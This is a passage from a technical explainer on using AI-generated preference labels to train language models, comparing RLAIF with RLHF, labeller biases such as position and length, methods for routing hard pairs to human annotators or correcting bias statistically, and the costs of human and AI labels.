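| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | 0 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0 | 182,831 |
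| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 965,442 |

People supplied about 43% of the comparisons. They also wrote the principles and example critiques, revisions and verdicts for the model to follow. Crowd workers made more than 18,000 further comparisons to evaluate the finished models.

The table leaves out the data used to train the labeller. The model that wrote the critiques had learned from human preferences. This dependence is easy to miss when the labeller is an off-the-shelf model. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes a labeller that works from a single broad instruction such as "best for humanity". It answers the request itself, criticises the candidate responses by comparing them with its own answer, and then picks the better one. The labellers were the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta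 had trained on more than a million comparisons by its own annotators, so the method relies on far more human input than the single instruction suggests.

Principles are cheap to change, and anyone can read them. In an earlier post, also called *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic contrasted the explicit values in a constitution with those a model picks up implicitly from large-scale human feedback. Readers can't check values that are spread across tens of thousands of separate choices. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen their 16 principles ad hoc, and thought a wider group should help write later ones.

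Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is much longer, at over 35,000 tokens by the count of Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*. Anthropic released it in January 2026 for anyone to reuse. In its announcement, the company says that it uses the document in training, and that the document explains why the Claude models should act in certain ways, where the previous version listed standalone principles. The constitution is about half as much text as the 200 answers that Zhou and colleagues wrote for LIMA. It surely took longer to write per word, and its length doesn't show how many human labels Anthropic still collects.

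### RLAIF against RLHF at Google

Lee and colleagues changed mainly the labels, whereas Bai and colleagues had changed several things at once. They had PaLM 2 Large relabel existing human preference datasets, which contained about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and more than 40,000 pairs each for helpful and harmless dialogue. For each task they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a policy with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO. The policies and reward models were all versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

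Three people ranked the responses to each test prompt, without ties. For harmlessness, they instead marked each response as harmless or harmful, because many pairs were equally safe. The table gives the results with and without an adjustment that estimates the figure for responses of equal length.

| Measure | Unadjusted | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
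| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: SFT | 64% | 64% |

RLAIF and RLHF showed no statistically significant difference on summaries or helpfulness, but RLAIF was significantly better on harmlessness. Adjusting for length more than halves both policies' lead over SFT on summaries, because both wrote summaries about a fifth longer than the SFT model's. RLAIF's win rate against SFT falls from 71% to 59%. The adjustment barely changes the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF, whose summaries were nearly the same length.

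Because humans rated the outputs, the AI labeller's preferences couldn't directly inflate the final score, which makes this better evidence than most comparisons that rely on AI judges. Those preferences may have had a small indirect effect, since the researchers chose which version of each policy to test by having a language model compare candidates with the SFT model and by reading about a dozen examples themselves. They also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on SFT there after the length adjustment. The three reported tasks are therefore ones where preference training was already known to help.

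The tie is surprising in view of the reward models. Lee and colleagues tested them on human choices that neither had seen in training.

| Task | Reward model trained on human labels | Reward model trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on every task, even the one where RLAIF won. Part of the gap arises because the models trained on human labels were tested on choices made by the same pool of annotators they had learned from. They may have learned some of those annotators' habits, which the new raters didn't share. The test pairs also came from the original datasets, whereas in reinforcement learning a reward model scores whatever the policy generates. Lee and colleagues concluded that accuracy on such pairs is only a rough guide to a reward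 model's usefulness, and that a proper evaluation requires training a policy with it and having people judge the results.

In side-by-side comparisons, the RLHF policy's summaries sometimes added plausible details that weren't in the post, such as the writer's age, and the RLAIF policy's sometimes contained run-on sentences. Neither difference was significant in a blind rating of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence. The paper estimates that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

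### Scoring without a reward model

In direct-RLAIF, Lee and colleagues' variant without a reward model, the labeller's own ratings serve as the reward, so there is no reward model to go out of date as the policy changes. The researchers average over the labeller's probabilities for the ratings from 1 to 10 instead of taking its most likely answer:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

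If the labeller gives 20% probability to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The researchers rescale the scores to between −1 and 1 and use them as the reward. Without averaging, most decent responses might get the same whole number, leaving no difference between them for the model to learn from.

People preferred the direct-RLAIF summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time, or 65% after the length adjustment. The fairest comparison is with a policy whose reward model was trained on labels from the same small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. People preferred the direct-RLAIF summaries in 60% of those comparisons, or 56% adjusted for length. The researchers suspect that training a reward model loses some of the information in the labeller's judgments, in addition to the problem that the policy's responses change during training.

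In direct scoring, the labeller scores every response throughout training, which is why Lee and colleagues used a small one. With a reward model, the labeller labels the data only once, so a developer can use a much larger labeller.

Ratings of two responses can also disagree with a direct ranking of them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports such disagreement in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. Switching to scores may therefore change what the policy learns, as well as saving a step.

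### Larger, equal and weaker labellers

Larger labelling models agree with human choices more often. Lee and colleagues measured this agreement on summaries, along with how often each model chose the same position after they swapped the two summaries.

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
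| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |

Bai and colleagues had found a similar trend on 438 hand-written comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Larger models identified the better response more often, especially when they reasoned before choosing, and the 52B model approached the accuracy of a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

A better labeller doesn't always produce a much better policy. PaLM 2 Extra-Small's labels agreed with human preferences 15 percentage points less often than PaLM 2 Large's. When each model labelled summaries to train an Extra-Small policy, people preferred the policy to the SFT model 68% of the time with the Extra-Small labeller and 71% with the Large one. The difference was not significant, and both figures were 59% after the length adjustment.

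Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They trained two policies on labels from PaLM 2 Large that differed only in the prompt, one with 76.1% agreement and one with 78.0%. People preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length, so a gap of under two points in agreement made a visible difference. The agreement rate doesn't show which labels fail to match. The Extra-Small labeller's mistakes came largely from its bias towards one position, and averaging over both orders pulls such labels towards a tie, where they do little damage. A prompt that leads a labeller to overlook the same quality in every pair could do more harm with fewer errors. This may explain the result, but two policies are too few to test it.

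In helpful dialogue with direct scoring, people still preferred the trained policy to its starting point 66% of the time, even though the labeller and the starting policy were identical models. A model can evidently recognise some of its better responses even though it doesn't reliably write them.

Later work has tested labellers far weaker than the policy. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained a weak model on a small set of human-labelled pairs and used it to label the rest. With labellers as small as OPT-125M (125 million parameters), the stronger policy sometimes performed as well as it did when trained on human labels.

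Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, improved on this by using the weak model's confidence. They usually trained the labeller on 30% of a dataset's labels, with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that it gives each response a score. It then labels the other 70%, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs with each pair's loss multiplied by

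$$C = 2\big(\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5\big)$$

Δ is now the gap between the labeller's scores for the preferred and the rejected response. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, a gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so pairs on which the labeller is nearly undecided get little weight.

With a 0.5B-parameter labeller and a 7B policy, this beat ordinary DPO trained on all the human labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the trained policy outscored its SFT version on 75.2% of prompts, compared with 72.7% for the policy trained on every human label. On the TL;DR summaries, the figures were 64.4% and 63.4%. The benefit was smaller for larger policies. When both methods trained on the same 70% of the Anthropic pairs, the lead over human labels was 9.9 points for a 1.5B policy and 1.8 points for a 14B one.

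The labellers matched the human choice on only about 65% of pairs, so their judgement is unlikely to be better than people's. The weighting is a more likely explanation. Without it, the weak labels did about as well as human labels on average, sometimes a little better or worse. The human labels in the main comparisons were not weighted. They also include many pairs on which people disagree, and giving those pairs less influence might have helped human-label DPO just as much.

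There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. A reward model did all the scoring, each result comes from a single run, and the main claim, that using 20% of the labels works better than using all of them, is based on the difference between 70.3% and 69.7%. The study also counts UltraFeedback's labels as human, although GPT-4 supplied them.

A labeller of this kind closely resembles the reward model in RLHF, since both learn from human comparisons and then judge pairs that no person has seen. Afzali and colleagues add evidence that the labeller can be tiny, and that a developer with limited human labels can do better by training a labeller on them than by training the policy on them directly. The second finding held at every split of the data that they tried.

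### Labels or answers from the same model

A strong model that can compare two responses can usually also write one. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a model is better used to write responses or to compare them. Many open models of the time were trained with SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, then with DPO on labels from the stronger GPT-4. The gain from the DPO stage might have come from introducing GPT-4, regardless of whether it wrote answers or labelled them.

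The experiment used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-posted conversations. In the AI-feedback version, each base model first trained on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 compared a GPT-3.5 answer with the model's own, and the model then trained on these comparisons using DPO. In the SFT version, the same base model trained on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then judged the finished models on AlpacaEval. The researchers repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude in GPT-4's place.

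For most base models, AI feedback raised win rates by more than ten points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT alone on answers from the stronger model that supplied the labels did as well or better in every case. When the stronger model supplied both the SFT answers and the labels, the preference stage added little or nothing. In a smaller test on Mistral 7B, DPO on GPT-4's labels gained 14.4 points over the model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, and SFT on GPT-4's answers gained about 20. PPO gained 3.4, though a limited computing budget probably held it back.

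A toy problem with 100 possible responses shows how this can happen. The teacher's responses centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Even with a flawless labeller and half a million pairs, preference training on the student's own responses leaves it well below the teacher, because it almost never samples the best responses. Training the student to imitate the teacher's responses brings it directly to the teacher's level.

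The choice of judge may have favoured imitation. Gudibande and colleagues had shown that imitators pick up a strong model's style much more readily than its knowledge, and AlpacaEval mainly measures how good an answer looks to an AI judge. Here the judge was also the model being imitated, and Sharma and colleagues used win rates without correcting for length. But the AI-feedback models also had an advantage, because they were trained on the judge's preferences, collected with the same prompt template as in the final test.

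Whether the objection holds depends mostly on whether the developer has access to a model that writes better answers than the policy. It applies to the main result of Lee and colleagues, because PaLM 2 Large could have written the summaries instead of labelling them, and the study has no SFT model trained on summaries it wrote. It doesn't apply to their direct scoring of helpful dialogue, where the labeller was the starting policy and so couldn't write better answers. Nor does it apply to the weak labellers of 2024 and 2026, because a 125M model's labels can help train a 13B model even though its answers would be no use as examples.

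Sharma and colleagues didn't extend the argument to human feedback, because people who write thousands of demonstrations may not put in the effort that the best answers need. For a person, comparing two answers is also less work than writing one, but a language model has to read both answers to compare them, which can take more computation than writing a single answer. Sharma and colleagues also saw a place for AI feedback in making models safer, where better answers aren't the only goal.

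Later results are mixed. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models of 2025 learned to reason by SFT alone, as the objection recommends. Olmo 3's developers, by contrast, reported that further SFT on answers from Qwen 3 32B made their model worse, while preference training that paired the same answers with weaker ones improved it. After SFT, another model's answers can therefore be more useful in preference pairs than as demonstrations. A developer training the strongest model available has no better model to imitate, so the labeller's ability to recognise a good response matters more than its ability to write one.

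## Errors in AI labels and their combination with human labels

As with human annotators, collecting more labels averages out an AI labeller's random errors but reinforces any that all lean the same way.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose the Moon account about the rocket and the suits is short, the one about orbital mechanics is long, and people score the short one half a point higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose the short account 62% of the time. A careless labeller that shares their taste but flips 30% of its answers at random chooses it 55% of the time. A length-biased labeller instead adds one point to the longer response's score, which puts the short account half a point behind, so this labeller chooses the short account only 38% of the time.

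The table gives the probability that most of the labels on pairs like this favour the short account.

| Labels collected | Careless labeller | Length-biased labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 20% |
| 101 | 84% | 0.6% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | practically 0 |

The same bias does less damage when people have a strong preference. If the short account led by two points, the biased labeller would still choose it 73% of the time, compared with 88% for people. A fixed bias therefore reverses the preference only in close comparisons.

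Using several AI labellers helps only if their errors differ, and in practice their errors often overlap. Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement among their five best judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 between judges and 0.28 between judges and people. When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Choosing models from different companies would not have removed the overlap, because judges from the same family agreed with each other about as much as other pairs did. However, only one annotator labelled each comparison, so some of the shared errors may instead reflect that person's quirks.

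### Position, length and family

The twelve judges in that study gave the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two responses swapped positions. They chose the first position in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in 4.2%. Qwen2.5 7B chose the first position both times in 45.7% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2.2%, while GPT-5 slightly favoured the second. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, turns most of these position-driven choices into ties.

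No such trick removes length bias. The AI judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did in 60.2%. In comparisons of overall quality, the judges favoured longer responses no more than people did when the two lengths differed by less than 25%, but did so 9.1 percentage points more often when one response was at least twice as long. Longer responses also contain different material, so length may not account for the whole gap. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested models that judge images as well as text, found them even more vulnerable to verbosity than to position.

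When judges favoured a related model, they did so by 5.2 to 11.0 points, with the largest bias shown by GPT-5 towards GPT-4's responses. Judges did not always favour related models, however. GPT-4o mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.0.

A judge may also prefer answers from its own model family because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) sets out to separate that preference from bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) handles this for medical answers by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks other judges give the same answer. A model that writes strong answers therefore doesn't count as biased just for ranking them highly.

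### Where agreement falls

The biases matter most on close comparisons, where AI labels agree with people much less often. For *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected preferences between short generated videos with sound. The easy pairs came from models of clearly different quality, while each hard pair came from one model given the same prompt twice. In pilot tests of 200 pairs each, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people on 80% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%.

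Text shows the same pattern. The chat figures below are from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, and the style figures from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Task | Model | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 60% |
| Chat (RewardBench) | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 76.1% |
| Style helps or misleads (RM-Bench) | Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, a reward model | 92.2% | 47.8% |

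In the last row, the better answer has the more impressive style in the easier pairs, while the worse answer has it in the harder ones. Another reward model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 42.1% on the harder pairs. Random error could pull accuracy down to 50% but not reliably below it, so this score is strong evidence that the model was choosing answers by style.

JudgeBench provides the closest measurements for expert knowledge. Each of its pairs contains one objectively better answer to a difficult question. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, got every coding pair right at its highest effort setting but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs. Raising its effort from low to high added 20 points on reasoning pairs and 4.5 on knowledge pairs. Longer reasoning evidently helps more with answers a labeller can work out than with those that require recall. Newer models would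 probably score higher on all of these, but the Gemini 3.1 result, from 2026, shows that some pairs are still hard to label.

Agreement between AI and human labels can also fall sharply in particular languages. Three of Mikhailov and colleagues' AI judges matched people only 6% of the time on safety in Yoruba, because they nearly always picked a winner where people saw a tie.

Reading an AI labeller's explanations does little to expose its mistakes, because a wrong verdict usually comes with a coherent argument for it. Annotators who saw only the explanations for wrong verdicts could tell which response the labeller had chosen 87% of the time, and the explanations pointed to the correct verdict in only 2% of cases.

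### Sending the difficult pairs to people

If AI labels fail mainly on hard pairs, a developer can reserve human labelling for those. Huang and colleagues knew in advance which pairs were hard, so they had Gemini label 4,390 easy pairs and people label all 9,146 hard ones, recording which aspects of quality decided each choice. Gemini then wrote explanations for the hard pairs, and the researchers kept the 4,436 that matched both the human choice and the reasons for it.

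The resulting reward model agreed with people's choices on 66.0% of 250 new hard pairs, compared with 54.8% for the model it started from. It was then used to train a video generator. In 4,000 three-way choices, people picked clips from that generator 62.3% of the time, clips from a version trained on automatic quality metrics 27.6% of the time, and clips from the original generator 10.1% of the time.

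Usually nobody knows beforehand which pairs are hard. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) trains a router to decide whether a person or a model should label each one. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find the hard pairs with a reward model instead:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels.
2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Strong agreement suggests an easy pair with a correct label, while weak agreement or disagreement suggests a hard pair or a mistake.
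3. They reverse the labels at the very bottom of the ranking without asking anyone, and have people label the pairs just above.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with strong agreement. They leave out the doubtful ones in between.
5. They repeat the cycle, then use the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

When people labelled 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs (HH-RLHF), accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. When they labelled 7% of the TL;DR summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Lee and colleagues' reward models reached only 72% to 79% on similar data labelled entirely by people, so the test labels behind the higher figures were probably more consistent than ordinary annotators' choices.

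The researchers also trained policies with DPO on the finished labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged them against the SFT model.

| Source of the labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% from people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% from people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The mixture in the second row barely helped because it corrected so few labels. If an AI labeller is wrong on a quarter of pairs, having people label a random 6% corrects only 1.5% of the dataset. Choosing the pairs well raises that figure, but it wasn't enough on its own. When Xu and colleagues targeted the human labels but neither repeated them nor dropped the doubtful AI labels, five rounds raised HH-RLHF accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A few hundred corrections have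 little influence on a reward model that is also learning from thousands of labels with the opposite bias, so they need extra weight before the model will apply them to similar pairs.

Reversing labels without human review can help when the errors are systematic, because a label that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right. Reversing random labels gains nothing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised an 8B reward model's average score over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

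### Confident mistakes

Many routing methods send people the items that the AI labeller is least certain about. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to divide general annotation work among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. It calibrates the two uncertainty thresholds so that the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit with high probability, and reports a 78.5% cut in annotation cost.

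Uncertainty is a poor guide to systematic bias, however, because a biased labeller can be confidently wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, estimate the size of the error directly. If the labeller gives probability *p* to the first response, and a group of other models gives it μ on average, the expected squared error is

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

A pair always scores 0.25 when the labeller is undecided (*p* = 0.5). A pair scores 0.65 when the labeller gives a probability of 0.9 and the other models give 0.2, so this pair goes to a person first. Routing by uncertainty would instead choose the pair on which the labeller is undecided.

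Ding and colleagues tested their method on simulated people with different tastes, giving extra weight to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the labeller predicted badly. With true labels on 20% of comparisons and AI labels on the rest, the method closed 75% to 86% of the gap between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. Routing by uncertainty with the same weights closed 40% to 49%. The gap itself was small, and the method's average prediction score was only 0.3 to 0.5 points better than that of the next-best method.

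The approach depends on the other models making different mistakes from the labeller. When strong models share an error, as Mikhailov and colleagues' judges often did, μ and *p* agree and no person reviews the pair.

Human labels can also serve as examples for the AI labeller. In one round of the Skywork pipeline, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models human-labelled pairs similar to the pair being labelled added 0.9 points. Lee and colleagues found that a fixed set of examples could lower agreement on summaries, so matching the examples to the pair may matter. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no gain.

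### Correcting the bias statistically

Another way to use human labels is to measure the AI labeller's bias and subtract it. Suppose the length-biased labeller judges 10,000 pairs like the Moon pair and chooses the short account in 38% of them. People then label another 500 pairs, drawn at random, and choose the short account in 61% of them, while the AI labeller chooses it in 37% of the same 500. Its bias is therefore about −24 points, and subtracting that from 38% gives 62%, the true figure. Pooling all 10,500 labels instead gives 39%.

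Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this to the DPO loss. Let ℓ(π; *z*) be the loss of policy π on a pair with label *z*, and write *ẑ* for an AI label and *z* for a human one. With *N* AI-labelled pairs and *n* pairs that have both labels, the corrected loss is

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi; \hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell(\pi; \hat z_j) - \ell(\pi; z_j)\big]$$

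The first term is ordinary DPO on AI labels. The second estimates how far those labels distort the loss. The weight *w* is needed because the human-labelled pairs often come from an older dataset, with responses from other models. For each pair, *w* is its probability under the source of the AI-labelled responses divided by its probability under the source of the human-labelled ones, so pairs more typical of the AI-labelled data count for more.

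The method makes no assumption that the AI labels are unbiased. It does assume that:

- both sets of pairs use the same distribution of prompts;
- the human-labelled data cover the kinds of response that the AI labeller judges;
- human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and some policy in the class can express the underlying reward;
- the human labels are independent of one another and are themselves the right target.

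Under the more favourable of the paper's two sets of conditions, the error from a sample of *n* human labels is proportional to √(ν/*n*), where ν is the rate at which the AI labeller and people disagree. Ignoring constants, 1,000 human labels at 20% disagreement are as useful as 5,000 without AI labels. An AI labeller that agrees with people more often therefore reduces the number of human labels needed.

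Xia and colleagues tested the correction with biases they introduced on purpose. For summaries, they adjusted Qwen3 1.7B to favour longer ones until it matched the target labels only 63.1% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for the human annotators and also judged the trained policies against reference summaries.

| Share of pairs with target labels | DPO on mixed labels | Corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|
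| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. DPO trained only on target labels had a win rate of 81.6%, so with 20% target labels the correction recovered slightly less than a third of the win rate lost by mixing labels. With 10% target labels, the corrected version did about as well as the uncorrected version did with 30%. A second judge from the GPT-6 family, which was not used in training, also favoured the corrected policy at every share of target labels, though only slightly at 5%.

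A related online method from the same paper, called DIPO, was less reliable. With 30% target labels, its win rate under the GPT-6 judge was 63.5%, compared with 68.8% for the uncorrected version. This is possibly because DIPO's policy moves away from the responses in the labelled sample during training. The weights on a few pairs would then grow very large, so the method caps them, which leaves some of the bias in place. Haiku rated the two versions about equally with the same share of target labels, so the correction may also have fitted Haiku's preferences more than a general standard of quality.

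Routing and statistical correction don't combine easily. The correction needs a sample of human labels that represents the whole dataset or can be reweighted to represent it. Routing collects human labels where the AI labeller is worst, so treating them as a random sample would greatly overstate the AI labeller's bias. A developer can use both methods by also having people label some randomly chosen pairs for the correction.

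### When the annotators are wrong

All these methods treat human choices as correct, although people also miss factual errors and favour longer answers. Better agreement with careless annotators could therefore make a model worse. The RLTHF results give this some support, because policies trained on the full set of human labels did worse than those trained on the filtered mixture. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise and bias in the human labels, but an AI judge did the scoring, and its preferences may have been closer to GPT-4o's than to the human annotators'.

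The Skywork experiments give the most direct evidence. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers measured how much each set improved a reward model that initially scored 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what to look for | 1.1 |
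| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol | 3.2 |

Unaided human labels added little more than the 0.1 points gained from AI filtering, so the objection holds for quick crowd work. But the same people produced much better labels when they could check facts and run code. That favours buying fewer, more careful labels, which routing and correction make possible because they need people for only a small share of the pairs. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators spent 12 minutes on each comparison, which is feasible for a thousand pairs but unaffordable for a million.

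Another approach is to train the labeller on the reasons for a choice as well as the choice. In *RIGHTDIFF*, the labeller first lists the differences between two responses and marks which ones matter. Chen and colleagues reward it only when its verdict is right, and in proportion to how well its stated differences match a reference list, so a labeller that picks the right response because it is longer gets little reward. Their 8B model scored 82.6% on the hard RewardBench chat pairs, above GPT-4o's 76.1% but only slightly ahead of the best comparable 8B model at 81.1%. A larger language model wrote the reference lists, and the researchers discarded those whose verdict contradicted the dataset's original label, so an annotator's error can still affect which reasons the labeller learns.

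## The price of labels and the division of a fixed budget

Careful human labels cost more than quick ones. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many labels to buy, from whom, and whether to choose demonstrations or comparisons. The prices differ by a factor of millions.

### The price of one comparison

Lee and colleagues estimated that it costs $0.67 to have a person compare two summaries and $0.06 to have a language model do it. Others have since cited the $0.67 as money that they paid, but they worked out both figures from 2023 price lists. Google Cloud's annotation service charged $90 to $129 for 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 a unit, and a Reddit post with two summaries averaged 304 words:

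$$\frac{304}{50} \times \$0.11 \approx \$0.67$$

For the AI label they used the price of GPT-4, which was $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. The labeller read 830 tokens and wrote a 61-token explanation, and it did this twice, with the summaries in both orders:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1{,}000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1{,}000}\right) \approx \$0.057$$

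The experiments used PaLM 2 as the labeller, so even this figure is for a different model. The estimates also leave out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up an AI labeller.

AI prices have fallen a long way since then. The table repeats the calculation with late-2026 prices from Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| Labeller | Price per million tokens read / written | One comparison | AI comparisons for the price of one human one |
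|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | $30 / $60 | $0.057 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | $4 / $20 | $0.0091 | 74 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00023 | about 3,000 |

Anthropic charges half these prices for work that can wait, such as labelling a fixed dataset. The last column compares 2026 AI prices with a 2023 human price, so it is only a rough guide. Token counts have also changed because Anthropic's newer models divide text into tokens differently.

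The length of the explanation affects the cost more than either of these. If Opus 5.5 wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict instead of 61, a comparison would cost $0.047, not far below the 2023 figure. Lower prices therefore let a developer buy either more labels or more reasoning per label with the same budget.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra and colleagues report using GPT-4o in February 2025 to produce training data for grade-school maths. Each demonstration cost $0.0023, about twice the $0.0011 for a preference label. For the demonstrations, GPT-4o wrote several solutions to each problem and the researchers kept the correct ones. For the preferences, a small Llama model wrote the candidate solutions and GPT-4o only scored them from 1 to 5.

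### What experts charge

Choosing between two short summaries is among the easiest labelling tasks. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about AI data workers, describes a more demanding project at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. Several hundred people wrote sample user requests, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. One of the workers found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting work from $45 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys.

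At these rates, the copywriter earns $135 for a three-hour task and the lawyer earns $1,200. The developer pays more. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, according to a financial document summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, so the developer would pay roughly $200 for the copywriter's task and $1,800 for the lawyer's.

But a task like this produces written criteria as well as a demonstration. An AI labeller can apply those criteria to any number of new answers, so part of the money spent on the task goes towards a reusable reward, as it does with comparisons that train a reward model.

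Developers still spend heavily on human work, even though AI labels are cheaper. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruitment company's blog post, cites a *Time* investigation that put each major laboratory's spending on human data at roughly $1 billion a year. These totals cover model evaluation as well as training, so they can't be converted into a number of labels.

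### Labels against computing

For SFT and DPO on small models, computing is very cheap compared with human labels. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, timed their own training runs and priced them at GPU rental rates. The cost per example ranged from $0.00002 for SFT on a 1-billion-parameter model to $0.0003 for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. They put human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00 per example, about 1,700 to 50,000 times as much.

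Raghavendra and colleagues' training costs fall in the same range. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples took about an hour of rented GPU time, which cost about $1.75, or $0.000175 per example. (Their appendix gives $0.00001, which is an arithmetic error.) Both groups used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training every weight would cost more.

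The gap between labelling and training costs is much smaller with AI labels. Wang and colleagues assume a price of $0.001 per synthetic label, at which training an 8B model with DPO adds as much as 30% to the labelling cost. At the Haiku 5.5 price of $0.00023 per comparison, training can cost more than the label. Their premise that annotation is the dominant cost holds for human labels, but not for the cheapest AI labels.

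Online reinforcement learning on a large model falls well outside this range. If a DPO pair contains two responses of 300 tokens, each update processes 600 tokens. An online method that samples 16 responses of 5,000 tokens to the same prompt processes 80,000 tokens, about 133 times as many. The model also has to generate these responses first, one token at a time, which is slower than processing finished text. A model ten times as large needs about ten times the computation for each token. Scoring the responses costs extra, and training may go through the same prompts several times.

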